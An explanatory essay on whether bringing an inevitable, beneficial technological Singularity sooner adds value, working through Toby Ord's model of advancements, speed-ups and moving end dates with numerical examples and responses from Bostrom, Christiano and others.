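# Whether to bring an inevitable Singularity sooner

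## What the question asks and what it assumes

The Singularity is a rapid transition, brought about by greater-than-human intelligence, after which life is very different. Much of the later discussion goes back to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected technology to produce minds smarter than any human. Those minds would then drive progress themselves, including by making still smarter minds, and change would come far faster than people are used to. Vinge thought they could come from computers, large networks, close links between computers and their users, or biological improvement of the human intellect. He would have been surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

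In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The word's usage has since shifted, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found an institute devoted to the subject, later told readers to forget the word because it had picked up "unsavory connotations".

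Here "Singularity" has Vinge's meaning, plus the assumption that life afterwards is far better than life before. Vinge did not assume this, and he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. The assumption narrows the question to whether there is any value in making a good Singularity come earlier if it is coming anyway, and if so, how much and for whom.

### Happening at all, going well, happening sooner

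People who want a Singularity may want it to happen at all, to go well, or to happen sooner, and these aims can conflict. For example, someone who fears that humanity will stagnate may strongly want a Singularity without caring when it happens, while a person worried about a botched attempt may want it to happen late.

Vinge's paper is about the first two. It discusses whether the Singularity is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events so as to survive. The date appears only as a forecast, and Vinge admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable if the event were a thousand years away rather than twenty.

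The Singularitarians, a small movement that formed around 2000, are harder to classify. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", which is about whether it happens at all. But *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target date of 2010, with 2005 preferred. Yudkowsky thought that weapons built with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, might soon be able to wipe out humanity, and that smarter-than-human AI had to arrive first. He wanted speed in order to make sure there would be a Singularity, so this argument for 2005 would not have applied if nanotechnology had turned out to be harmless.

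The Singularity Institute at first treated hastening the Singularity and making it go well as one aim, but later separated them. Founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality (MIRI, 2024). If that were true, the Singularity would go well by itself, and only its date would be left to work on. Yudkowsky came to think the assumption completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of building AI whose goals are good for humanity. In a later overview, the Institute accordingly gave its purpose as ensuring that the effects of advanced machine intelligence are beneficial. By 2024 MIRI was seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI,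 while still saying that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. These positions are consistent, because MIRI wants superintelligence both to be built and to go well, and is willing to accept a delay to achieve both.

### Two assumptions

To judge the value of an earlier date on its own, we have to hold the other two aims constant, and two assumptions let us do this.

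**Inevitability.** The question assumes that the Singularity will happen whatever anyone does, though nobody has to believe this to ask what follows from it. Vinge came close to asserting it when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he allowed that the Singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers suppose. MIRI's present policy also conflicts with the assumption, since it makes sense only if governments could stop the Singularity.

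If the Singularity is inevitable, nothing will destroy the world before it arrives, so nobody needs to hurry to make sure it happens. The race against nanotechnology is therefore no longer a reason for speed. Any remaining reason must be a reason to prefer an earlier Singularity to a later one.

An event can be inevitable without having a fixed date. Everyone dies, for example, but smoking affects when. Inevitability and a fixed date are easy to confuse, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, accused the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil of roughly this confusion. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that the Singularity would happen, and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". The question of whether to bring the Singularity sooner assumes that its date can change. "Sooner" means earlier than the default date, which is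 when the Singularity would happen if nobody made a special effort to hasten or delay it.

Inevitability also reduces the credit anyone can claim. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. The first people to farm therefore probably only brought agriculture forward, which is a smaller contribution than giving humanity something it would never otherwise have had.

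The **equal quality** assumption is that how well the Singularity goes does not depend on when it comes. Life ten years after a 2040 Singularity is as good as life ten years after a 2041 one, and the same holds for any other number of years. The chance of its going wrong is also the same. "Equally good whenever it comes" could also mean that the whole future contains the same total amount of good either way, but that would settle the question by definition. Here it means only that the course of life counted from the Singularity onward is the same, which leaves open whether the total changes.

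In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether, and when, to have a risky operation. The patient must consider, among other things, whether a more skilful surgeon will become available later. The assumption of equal quality rules out a better surgeon later, so the operation is as likely to succeed this year as next and the patient has no medical reason to wait.

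Few people who write on the subject think the assumption is true, and in Bostrom's models the risk of catastrophe falls as safety research advances. It is useful because it separates the value of an earlier date from the value of a better outcome. A later section drops the assumption.

### Nineteen years instead of twenty

An example without superintelligence is a village that drinks bad water but will have a lasting supply of clean water in 20 years. An engineer finds a way to finish the pipes in 19.

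A sceptic may say that the engineer has achieved nothing, because the village was going to get clean water anyway. A visitor in year 30 or year 50 could not tell which of the two histories had happened. On this view, there was no reason to hurry, since everyone ends up at the same point.

The sceptic is right about year 30 but has left out year 20. The villagers drink bad water that year in one history and clean water in the other, and no later year makes up the difference.

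For example, suppose a year of life in the village is worth 1 unit with bad water and 5 units with clean water. Over the next 100 years, the village would by default have 20 years at 1 and 80 years at 5, for a total of 420. With the engineer's help, it would have 19 years at 1 and 81 years at 5, for a total of 424. The gain of 4 is the difference in value between a year with clean water and a year with bad water.

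The sum counts every year equally, so impatience plays no part in it. Starting clean water earlier is better because the village gets more of it. By contrast, moving a single festival from year 20 to year 19 would give the village the same festival, so a perfectly patient person would have no reason to prefer the earlier date. Ord says that bringing progress in general forward, where it does good, also creates more value and does not just shift a fixed amount to an earlier time. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter essay on the same theme, describes the trade as skipping a year at the current quality of life and getting an extra year at the final quality.

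Still, the sceptic is partly right. The engineer deserves credit for only one extra year of clean water, which in the example is 4 units out of 424. Likewise, even if a Singularity would be wonderful, it does not follow that hastening it would be equally wonderful. The size of the gain depends on the difference between the old and new levels and on how much time the effort saves.

The answer also depends on things the village case assumes without argument. The count stops after 100 years in both histories, so an earlier start does not bring an earlier end. The case leaves out which villagers are still alive in year 20. The engineer saves a full year, and the water reaches every house on the day the pipes are finished. Later sections test the answer by removing these assumptions and considering what else might be lost in a year's delay.

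### Value at a moment, value over time, and whose value counts

The village sum has a general form, which comes from Ord. Picture a graph with time along the bottom. The height of the curve at any moment is the instantaneous value of humanity: how much value the world is producing per unit of time just then. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. In symbols, if v(t) is the instantaneous value at time t, and the future runs from now (t = 0) to an end point τ, then

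V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ.

In the village example, 1 and 5 are heights of curves, while 420 and 424 are areas under the curves. The sceptic compared the heights of two curves at a late date and found them equal, but the engineer's argument depends on the areas.

What the curve's height measures depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian, it is the happiness in the world at that moment minus the suffering. Others may want to count knowledge or art, or to lower a moment's value for inequality. Ord requires only that value be at least roughly a quantity, so that it makes sense to add it up, and that each part of it belong to a particular time. The second requirement excludes some views, such as the view that the best future is the one with the highest average wellbeing among all the people who ever live, because that average can't be divided among particular years.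 The graph also leaves out moral considerations that are not about value, such as unbreakable rules, so the area under the curve would not show whether a particular means of hastening the Singularity was wrong on those grounds.

The graph also leaves open whose lives it should include. The impersonal view counts possible future people as much as existing ones, including people who will exist only if we act one way and not another. The person-affecting view considers how outcomes affect particular people, which here means those already alive. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains why this excludes the children of 2060, even though they will be particular people too. Any action large enough to matter to the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people come to exist. Speeding up the Singularity would therefore hardly ever make a given future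 person better off, because it would mostly replace that person with somebody else.

In the village, someone who holds the impersonal view counts the whole improved year for whoever is living there by then, while someone who holds the person-affecting view counts it only for today's villagers. A villager who will die halfway through that year would never taste clean water without the engineer. The earlier date is better on both views, but they measure different things and can differ greatly on how much better it is.

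Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Examples include extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. As long as equal quality is assumed, an earlier Singularity carries the same existential risk as a later one, so the risk doesn't affect the comparison.

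### How the question developed

The Singularitarians of 2000 argued for speed, but mostly as a means to survival. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that every year's delay in spreading through space wastes an enormous amount of potential value, but that standard, impersonal utilitarians should still care far more about safety than about speed. He thought the case for speed was stronger for those who hold the person-affecting view, because people alive now have to survive until the benefits arrive.

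Ord's framework, which reached a wider public through the Forethought essay of July 2024, is more general. It covers any change that moves the course of future events earlier, with or without a Singularity, and it showed how much depends on what eventually ends human history. Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 with the paper on timing. That February, Clark (2026) summed up its message in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, as the view that superintelligence could be worth pursuing for human health even at some risk to the species. Bostrom writes only from the standpoint of existing people in the paper. He had planned a companion analysis from the impersonal standpoint, but put it off to future work "which might never get done".

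## What a year's advancement adds when the end date is fixed

The village example covered 100 years and a single improvement. Ord derives a general formula for what bringing progress forward adds to the whole future. Applying it requires surprisingly little information about what happens in that future.

An advancement shifts the curve of instantaneous value to the left, so that humanity reaches every later level sooner by some amount of time, written δt. If v(t) is the default curve, the new one is

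v*(t) = v(t + δt).

After a one-year advancement, life in 2050 is as good as it would otherwise have been in 2051, and life in 2500 is as good as it would have been in 2501. Taken literally, this means the world would jump a year ahead overnight. Ord presumes that it would instead reach the new level gradually, over a period about as long as the advancement, but he considers the difference too small to be worth modelling.

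Suppose also that the end date, τ, is fixed, for example because humanity lasts until the sun burns out or a large asteroid hits. A history that runs a year ahead then reaches the end of the default course of events a year before τ. Ord fills the last year by imagining how the default history would have continued if humanity had survived past τ. The next section covers the case where progress also brings the end forward, which changes the answer a great deal.

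### The first slice, the middle and the extra slice

Now cut the default curve, together with its imagined continuation, into three pieces:

- A is the first slice, from now until δt from now.
- B is everything from there to the default end date.
- C is the continuation, a slice of length δt that by default never happens.

The default future consists of A and then B, so its value is V = A + B. The advanced future skips A, begins with B, gets through B with δt to spare, and spends the remaining time on C. Its value is V* = B + C. Subtracting one from the other gives

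V* − V = C − A.

B contains nearly everything humanity will ever do, but it adds the same amount to the total in both futures. It happens sooner in the advanced future, but the sum counts every moment equally whenever it comes.

C − A is exact. To estimate it without knowing the curve in detail, Ord treats A and C as narrow rectangles. If v₀ is the instantaneous value now and v_τ the instantaneous value at the end, then A is about v₀ × δt and C is about v_τ × δt. The gain is therefore roughly

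δV ≈ (v_τ − v₀) × δt,

or the final value minus the present value, times the length of the advancement.

The rectangles are accurate if value changes slowly near the two ends. If it changes by less than 5 per cent a year, A and C are each accurate to within 5 per cent for advancements of up to a year. Ord thinks a full year's advancement would be very hard to achieve, perhaps taking something like a year's effort from everyone alive, and that realistic advancements are more like days. For advancements that small, the estimates are accurate to better than one part in 1,000. These margins apply to A and C separately, so if the final value were only slightly above the present one, small errors in each could exceed the difference between them. By assumption, life after the Singularity is far better than life now, so C is much larger than A and this problem doesn't arise.

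### An example with a Singularity in it

Suppose life is worth 1 unit a year until a Singularity in year 20, and 100 units a year from then until humanity ends in year 1,000. The total is 20 × 1 + 980 × 100 = 98,020. If the Singularity comes in year 19 instead, the total is 19 × 1 + 981 × 100 = 98,119. The gain is 99, which matches the formula's result of (100 − 1) × 1.

The approximation works despite the hundredfold jump because it assumes slow change only at the two ends of the curve. The jump is in B, which both histories contain in full, so its size and suddenness do not affect the estimate.

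The jump would affect the gain if it fell inside the period that the advancement skips. Suppose the Singularity were only six months away and everything were advanced by a year. A would then contain half a year at 1 and half a year at 100, for a total of 50.5, and the gain would be 100 − 50.5 = 49.5 instead of 99. The gain is halved because an event six months away can be brought forward by at most six months.

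We can also compare the two histories date by date. They differ only between years 19 and 20, when life is worth 100 in one and 1 in the other, so the difference is again 99. Both methods divide up the same area, but in this one the extra good year comes right after the earlier Singularity, whereas in C − A it comes at the very end of history.

The table changes the example in several ways, with a one-year advancement each time.

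| The future | Default total | Total with the advancement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 until year 20, then 100 until year 1,000 | 98,020 | 98,119 | 99 |
| The same, but lasting until year 1,000,000 | 99,998,020 | 99,998,119 | 99 |
| Value 1 until year 20, then 1,000 until year 1,000 | 980,020 | 981,019 | 999 |
| A steady climb from 1 to 100 over 1,000 years, with no jump | 50,500 | 50,599 | 99 |
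| As in the first row, but only 10 a year from year 400 to year 500 | 89,020 | 89,119 | 99 |
| As in the first row, but only 0.5 a year from year 900 on | 88,070 | 88,069.5 | −0.5 |

The steady climb has no Singularity, yet the gain is the same because the curve starts and ends at the same levels. The gain is spread evenly over the 1,000 years, each of which is better by 0.099. In the future with a bad century, the advancement makes the trouble both start and end a year sooner, and these two effects cancel.

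### Duration and height

In the second row of the table, the future is a thousand times longer, but the extra year is still worth 99. Humanity stays a year ahead for ever, but a longer plateau doesn't make that lead more valuable. Each year on the plateau is just like the last, so being a year ahead makes no difference to anyone's life. As a share of the total, the gain falls from about a thousandth to about a millionth.

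Ord compares an advancement with a permanent rise in value of a fixed size, which he calls a gain in a narrower sense. The permanent rise is worth its size multiplied by the whole duration of the future. An advancement is worth more than the permanent rise if the years advanced are a larger share of humanity's lifespan than the rise is of the gap between present and final value. In the first row, one year is a thousandth of the lifespan, so bringing the Singularity forward by a year is worth as much as improving each of the 1,000 years by a thousandth of the gap, or 0.099 units. In a million-year future, a permanent rise of that size would be worth a thousand times more, while the year's advancement would be worth the same as before. Reducing existential risk also becomes more valuable as the future gets longer, which is why Ord doubts that pure advancements can often compete with it.

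The value of a year's advancement depends directly on the height of the plateau, and 100 was an arbitrary choice. Ord gives two reasons why the final value might be far above today's. Lives could be much better, since people's best experiences are far better than their average ones, and there could be many more lives, since the Milky Way has over 100 billion planets. People disagree about how much the second reason counts. Someone who cares only about average wellbeing at each moment might put the plateau at 5 or 10 times the present level, while someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing might put it at billions of times that level. They could agree on every fact about an earlier Singularity and still differ by a factor of hundreds of millions on the value of a year's advancement.

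Duration matters indirectly if the value of each year keeps rising the longer humanity lasts. In the extreme case, value grows exponentially until the end, and an advancement raises the value of every later moment by the same proportion. With growth of 2 per cent a year, one year's advancement makes the entire future about 2 per cent better. Ord doubts that intrinsic value could grow like this over very long periods, and suggests that physical limits might instead allow growth with the cube of time, as humanity's descendants spread through space. The total value would then be a quarter of the final yearly value multiplied by the duration, so a year's advancement in a million-year future would add only about four millionths of the whole, four times the share that a plateau would give.

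### Moving the whole clock or only the Singularity

Strictly, an advancement moves everything earlier, but someone who hastens the Singularity may move only the Singularity. The years before it then pass much as they would have anyway, so the year lost, whose value must be subtracted, is the last one before the Singularity rather than the coming one. If ordinary life improves from 1 to 2 over the 20 years, that year is worth about 2, and the gain is about 98. This hardly changes the answer when life after the Singularity is far better.

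Outside this special case, the distinction can matter more. In the shorter essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines a burst of faster progress that leaves science, the economy, culture and moral norms all a year ahead. That lead should last after the burst ends. If only some fields advanced, the others might hold them back, and part of the lead could disappear.

*A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), by the economist Clancy, estimates the value of US income per person growing by 2.1 per cent in a single year instead of the usual 2 per cent, before returning to 2. Clancy compares the country to a runner who sprints briefly and then returns to the old pace, but stays ahead. In Ord's terms, the extra growth is an advancement of a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days.

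Clancy starts from an income of about $90,000 per person, so an extra 0.1 per cent is $90 a year. The average American has about 25 working years left, so the gain for 340 million people is $765 billion. Clancy assumes that the burst also speeds up medicine by the same 5 per cent, which adds 1.8 days to each person's life expectancy. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of the US government's range, those days are worth another $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion.

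This is a date-by-date count, and Ord's formula should give a similar answer for the income part. After 25 years of 2 per cent growth, $90,000 becomes about $147,700. Multiplying the difference of $57,700 by a twentieth of a year gives about $2,900 a person, while Clancy's $90 a year for 25 years comes to $2,250. The formula gives more because it includes growth in the extra income, which Clancy's rough version leaves out. A fuller model also comes to about $1.2 trillion after accounting for this growth, changes in population, people not yet born and a discount on distant benefits. Dollars are only a rough measure of value here, since an extra dollar does less for someone who is already rich.

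The AI policy researcher Krier (2026) drew on Clancy's estimate to argue against pausing AI development, saying that a pause would forgo an enormous amount of cumulative value and leave more people in absolute poverty for longer. Krier allows that some form of pause might sometimes be worth considering. The argument fits Ord's framework, in which a delay is an advancement with a negative δt and is bad in almost exactly the cases where an advancement would be good. But Clancy's trillion comes from shifting progress in general, and a pause would hold back one field. The loss would depend on how much other progress depended on that field. If a Singularity depended on it, the loss could be far larger than anything in Clancy's model, where growth continues at 2 per cent.

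### A lead that fades

The last row of the table has a gain of −0.5, although its Singularity is as good as the one in the first row and lasts for almost nine centuries. A permanent advancement moves everything after the Singularity a year earlier, including the decline in year 900. The period at 100 starts and ends a year sooner, so people get no extra years at that level. The overall effect is to replace a year at 1 with a year at 0.5.

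The lead may run out before then. For an advancement that fades, let t_e be the date when the default history catches up, and v_e the instantaneous value at that date. The advanced history reaches v_e early and stays there until the default history arrives at the same level. From then on the two are identical, and the advancement is worth about

δV ≈ (v_e − v₀) × δt.

For example, if the lead in the last row fades in year 500, the gain is 99 again. According to Ord, an advancement does the most good if it lasts until humanity's peak and no longer. A temporary lead can therefore be worth more than a permanent one. Neither the final value nor what determines the end date affects the gain from a temporary lead, because the lead is gone by then.

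Ord interprets Bostrom's 2003 argument about delays in spreading through space as being about an advancement of this kind. A civilisation that settles the stars sooner reaches its full scale sooner, so each second saved replaces a second at today's scale with one at full scale. The energy supply then dwindles on the same dates with or without the advancement, because the stars burn down whatever humanity does. The gain therefore depends on the value at the peak. If the advancement were permanent, the gain would instead depend on the value at the end, when the last stars are going out. That might be no higher than today's, in which case saving a second could look worthless.

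If the Singularity is followed by a flat plateau, the kind of advancement makes no difference, and both formulas give 99. The default history catches up in year 20, when its own Singularity happens, because the other history is still on the same plateau.

### How a speed-up differs

People often talk about "speeding up" progress when they mean an advancement. For instance, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished speeding up development from changing the world's trajectory, and counted the earlier arrival of certain innovations as speeding up. Ord would normally call an earlier arrival an advancement, and keeps "speed-up" for a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

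With a 1 per cent speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead keeps growing, so the curve is compressed towards the present instead of shifted as a whole. If progress is faster by a factor of γ (here 1.01), the new curve is v*(t) = v(γt).

To value it, suppose again that the end date is fixed. Humanity runs through the whole default future in a time of τ/γ. Average value over that period is the same as before, written v̄, because people spend proportionally less time at every level. The time left over is (1 − 1/γ)τ, and they spend it at roughly the final value. Compared with spending all of τ at the average, this gives a gain of

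δV ≈ (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ.

A speed-up is therefore good if the end is better than the average, whereas an advancement is good if the end is better than the present. The value of a speed-up also includes the duration τ, which the value of an advancement does not.

In the steady climb from 1 to 100 over 1,000 years, the average is 50.5 and a 1 per cent speed-up adds about 490, or five times as much as a one-year advancement. If the same climb takes a million years, the speed-up adds about 490,000 and the advancement still adds 99. With a Singularity and a plateau, as in the first row of the table, the average is already 98.02, close to the final 100, so a 1 per cent speed-up adds less than 20. It brings the Singularity forward by only about ten weeks, and there is no progress after the Singularity to speed up.

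Ord counts the agricultural and industrial revolutions as large speed-ups compared with what came before them. A Singularity would presumably be one too, compared with a world that never had one. But if a Singularity is inevitable, the default history already includes it and any acceleration it brings, so hastening it by a year produces a constant lead of one year.

### Views that the sum leaves out

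Ord's framework requires that value can be added up across time, and several moral views meet this requirement. The value at each moment can be everyone's total wellbeing, only the wellbeing above some threshold, the average among people alive at that moment, or a total that gives less weight to additional people when many are alive at once. Some person-affecting views also fit.

The formula doesn't apply if additional people matter less the more people have ever lived. An extra year after ten good years would then be worth more than an extra year after a million, so the gain would differ between the first two rows of the table. Someone with this view can still prefer an earlier Singularity, but can't use the formula to calculate how much better it would be.

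The framework also compares one definite future with another. Because nobody knows which future will happen, a fuller treatment would compare ranges of possible futures and their probabilities. Ord leaves this for later work.

The sum also excludes rights and duties. If hastening the Singularity meant breaking a promise, the total would still be 98,119 unless breaking it caused harm that changed the curve.

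## Whether the end of the future comes sooner too

The gain of 99 comes from C, the extra slice at the end of history. That slice exists only if humanity ends on the same date even though everything before it happens sooner. In the Forethought essay, Ord points out that it might not. Suppose some technology always leads to extinction soon after people discover it. A civilisation that is a year ahead will discover it, and die, a year sooner.

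In the running example, the Singularity then comes in year 19 and the end in year 999. Life is worth 1 a year for 19 years and 100 a year for 980 years, for a total of 98,019, compared with 98,020 by default. Hastening the Singularity makes the future slightly worse, even though life after it is just as good and lasts just as long.

In terms of slices, the advanced history still skips A and gets through B, but it ends before C. Its value is therefore V* = B, and

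V* − V = B − (A + B) = −A ≈ −v₀ × δt.

The loss is the current value per year times the length of the advancement, so it does not depend on what happens later. If life after the Singularity were worth 1,000 a year instead of 100, the loss would still be 1. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

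Comparing the histories date by date gives the same answer, since the earlier Singularity gains 99 between years 19 and 20 but loses a year worth 100 between years 999 and 1,000. Someone who cared only about the average quality of a year of human history would still prefer the earlier Singularity, since that average rises from 98.02 to about 98.12, though only because there is one fewer mediocre year.

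The argument doesn't require a known end date. Suppose the end comes at random, with a probability at any moment that depends only on how far civilisation has developed. The expected value of everything from the Singularity onward is then the same whenever the Singularity happens, so hastening it by a year only removes a year of life before it. Skipping that year would also avoid some danger if humanity might die out during it, but the assumption that the Singularity is inevitable rules out that possibility for now.

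Greaves and MacAskill (2019) had already noticed the problem in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They imagined a civilisation that ends with 10¹⁷ people living lives ten times as good as today's. One extra year of that civilisation would be worth more than 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everyone now alive. But they added in a footnote that if the causes of humanity's decline also come a year sooner, reaching the 2030 level of progress in 2029 just loses the value of 2029.

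Ord concludes only that historical evidence can't show that advancing progress is good, not that progress is bad. However much progress has improved people's lives so far, we can't tell from the record whether it has also shortened the future. The objection also doesn't change the value of having a Singularity at all. A thousand years at the present level would total only 1,000 units, so losing 1 unit out of 98,020 is no reason to want the Singularity never to happen.

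### Which endings move

The equal quality assumption covers how good life is after the Singularity, but not how long humanity survives. If it covered both, an earlier Singularity would necessarily mean an earlier end for humanity, and Ord's objection would succeed automatically. Since it doesn't, whether the end comes sooner depends on what kills humanity.

In the Forethought essay, Ord gives examples of both kinds of ending:

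- **Fixed:** the sun burns out, or a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid or a supervolcano strikes.
- **Moving:** a civilisation causes its own catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, uses up its resources too early, or slowly fills up with bureaucracy and decadence.

An asteroid follows its orbit regardless of what people have invented. But a weapon can't kill anyone until somebody builds it, and decay takes time to accumulate, so an end caused by either is likely to come sooner in a civilisation that is ahead of schedule.

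Faster progress could also lengthen the future. A civilisation that is a year ahead might be able to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise have killed everyone. Ord would be glad to see a convincing argument of this kind, but notes that there isn't much natural risk to remove. Fossil evidence suggests that this risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, and progress seems to be adding larger risks.

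Besides extinction, Ord considers another kind of end, a worldwide totalitarian regime that permanently makes life worse than it is today. The effect of an advancement then depends on whether the regime's starting date moves. In the last row of the earlier table, the decline came a year sooner along with everything else, so the advancement lost 0.5. If a regime had caused that decline by starting in year 900 regardless, the advancement would have gained 99.

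If the end also comes sooner, a lasting speed-up loses much more than an advancement does. In Ord's model, the speed-up gives people less time at every level and no extra time at the end. In the running example, a 1 per cent speed-up would bring the end forward to about year 990 and lose about 970 units, while hastening the Singularity by a year would lose only 1 unit.

### When the end moves part of the way

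The end may also move by less than the advancement, or by more. Let it move by k times the advancement, so that k = 0 is a fixed end and k = 1 is an end that moves just as far as everything else. The advanced history skips A, gets through B, and then has time for a share 1 − k of C. The gain per year of advancement is therefore about

(1 − k) × v_τ − v₀.

As before, this assumes that value changes slowly near both ends of the curve. The table shows the results for the running example, with the Singularity in year 19 instead of year 20.

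| k | Year of the end | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the future gets longer) | 1,001 | 98,219 | 199 |
| 0 (fixed end) | 1,000 | 98,119 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 999.5 | 98,069 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 999.1 | 98,029 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 999.01 | 98,020 | 0 |
| 1 (moving end) | 999 | 98,019 | −1 |
| 2 | 998 | 97,919 | −101 |

Bringing the Singularity forward by a year is worthwhile unless k exceeds 0.99. Only about four of the 365 days need to remain as extra time after the Singularity, because four days at a value of 100 a year are worth about as much as the skipped year at a value of 1.

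In general, the break-even value of k is 1 − v₀/v_τ. It is 0.8 for someone who thinks life after the Singularity will be five times as good as life now. If life will be a thousand times as good, the value is 0.999, and about nine hours of extra time are enough to break even.

If the future ends when resources run out, bringing the Singularity sooner can exactly break even. Suppose humanity lives off a fixed stock of 98,020 units, and each unit produces one unit of value whenever people use it. They use 1 unit a year until the Singularity in year 20 and 100 a year afterwards, so they run out in year 1,000. If the Singularity comes a year sooner, they use an extra 99 units in that year and run out 0.99 years sooner. The total value is 98,020 either way.

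Ord lists this ending among those that move, but here it makes an earlier Singularity neutral instead of slightly bad. If people after the Singularity got twice as much good out of each unit, they could live at the same level on 50 units a year. Then k would be 0.98, and the earlier Singularity would gain 1. With this kind of ending, an earlier Singularity does harm only if people after it get less out of each unit than people do now. In the longer work, Ord suggests that each place humanity settles in space might likewise supply a fixed stock of materials or energy instead of an endless stream of value.

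The formula also covers uncertainty about whether the end of humanity's future is fixed. If there is a chance p that it is fixed, and otherwise it moves by the full amount, the expected gain per year of advancement is p × v_τ − v₀, which is the earlier formula with p in place of 1 − k. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end is enough to break even. Ord gives this example and considers it a promising way to rescue the case for progress. In the running example, a 1 per cent chance is enough.

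### Very large benefits

Ord's objection seems to matter less the larger the benefits of the Singularity are. If the end moves by no more than the advancement, hastening the Singularity by a year can lose at most a year at today's level, while the possible gain grows with the value of life afterwards. Someone who values that life at a billion times today's needs only a one-in-a-billion chance that the date of the end is fixed to justify hastening the Singularity. If they value it at five times today's, the chance has to be at least one in five, and how humanity is likely to end becomes a serious practical question.

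But large benefits don't help if k can exceed 1. When k is 2, bringing the Singularity forward a year leaves one year less of life after it than the default, and the loss is 101. A 1 per cent chance of this would roughly cancel a 1 per cent chance of a fixed end, however good life became, because the loss grows with the benefits. For a sufficiently good Singularity, the choice therefore depends on whether k is below 1 on average, which would mean that starting sooner gives people more time after the Singularity on average. A hasty Singularity that left civilisation less stable could push k above 1, but then the date would affect how well things go, which the equal quality assumption excludes.

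How large k is likely to be after a Singularity depends on what ends the future. By year 500 of the running example, quality of life has been at 100 for centuries in both histories. If one history still ends a year before the other, the cause must depend on how much time has passed since the Singularity. It might be a shrinking stock of resources, slowly accumulating decay, or progress towards a fatal invention.

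A fatal invention would probably come soon after the Singularity. If greater-than-human intelligence makes discoveries as quickly as Vinge expected, it should find the dangerous ones early, and a civilisation that has discovered nearly everything has few dangerous discoveries left to make. This makes k close to 1 in futures that end soon after the Singularity. For example, if humanity died ten years after it, the total would be 1,020 by default and 1,019 with the earlier date.

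A civilisation that survived this period would more probably face external limits, such as the death of the stars, and k would then be close to 0. Slow decay is harder to judge. Bureaucracy might keep accumulating even in a very intelligent civilisation, or its members might notice the problem and fix it. An average k above 0.99 would require near-certainty that humanity's end will move with the Singularity, and nobody has good enough evidence for that. The objection therefore probably doesn't defeat the case for speed when life afterwards is a hundred times better. It is much stronger against speeding up ordinary progress, where the final value may not be so far above the present one.

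### The plateau argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had questioned the long-term value of progress years before Ord's essay, but for a different reason. Better technology improves life and helps people develop still better technology. Christiano accepted that this explains why progress has been good so far, but argued that physical limits will stop growth long before humanity ends. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 per cent of its current rate for 1 per cent of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as all of modern society.

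Progress will therefore have leveled off by the time our distant descendants are alive, so progress today won't make their lives any better. Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People in the nineteenth century would be much better off, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years earlier. He thought changing which kinds of progress happen first was about ten times as important as speeding up progress overall. An example is learning how AI will develop instead of just making it develop faster.

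Ord replied that a plateau can make an advancement less important than other things without making it bad. One more year at the final level could still be worth a great deal if humanity had spread to billions of billions of worlds. An advancement can do harm only if it makes the curve end sooner. Ord wasn't sure that humanity would reach a plateau, since it might not survive that long.

Both are right about the running example. Hastening the Singularity does nothing for anyone alive in year 500, but if the date of the end is fixed, it still gains 99, just as Christiano's swap would have improved the nineteenth century. The gain is small compared with the total, which supports his view that other things matter more.

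Christiano also came close to Ord's objection. He thought that humanity itself creates nearly all the problems that could permanently change its future, so faster progress brings them on almost as quickly as it improves people's ability to deal with them. A critic answered that some dangers come from outside, such as asteroids or contact with aliens, and that a more advanced civilisation would be better prepared for them. Christiano put the combined chance of these below 0.01 per cent a year, but the critic pointed out that a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent adds up to about 10 per cent over a thousand years.

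### Later defences of speed

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an essay from the Irrationality Community blog, accepts Ord's distinction but favours faster progress. The blogger argues that a civilisation that destroys itself ends early, and that it has probably not spread far into space, concentrated its power in a few hands, and governed itself badly. Futures with fixed ends should therefore contain most of the value, so even if both kinds of ending are equally likely, people should act as though the end is fixed and try to advance progress.

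This conclusion fits the formula, but part of the argument for it doesn't. An advancement adds only a year at the final level, so the greater height of futures with fixed ends matters but their greater length doesn't. The blogger is right that a civilisation spread across many stars would probably reach a greater height.

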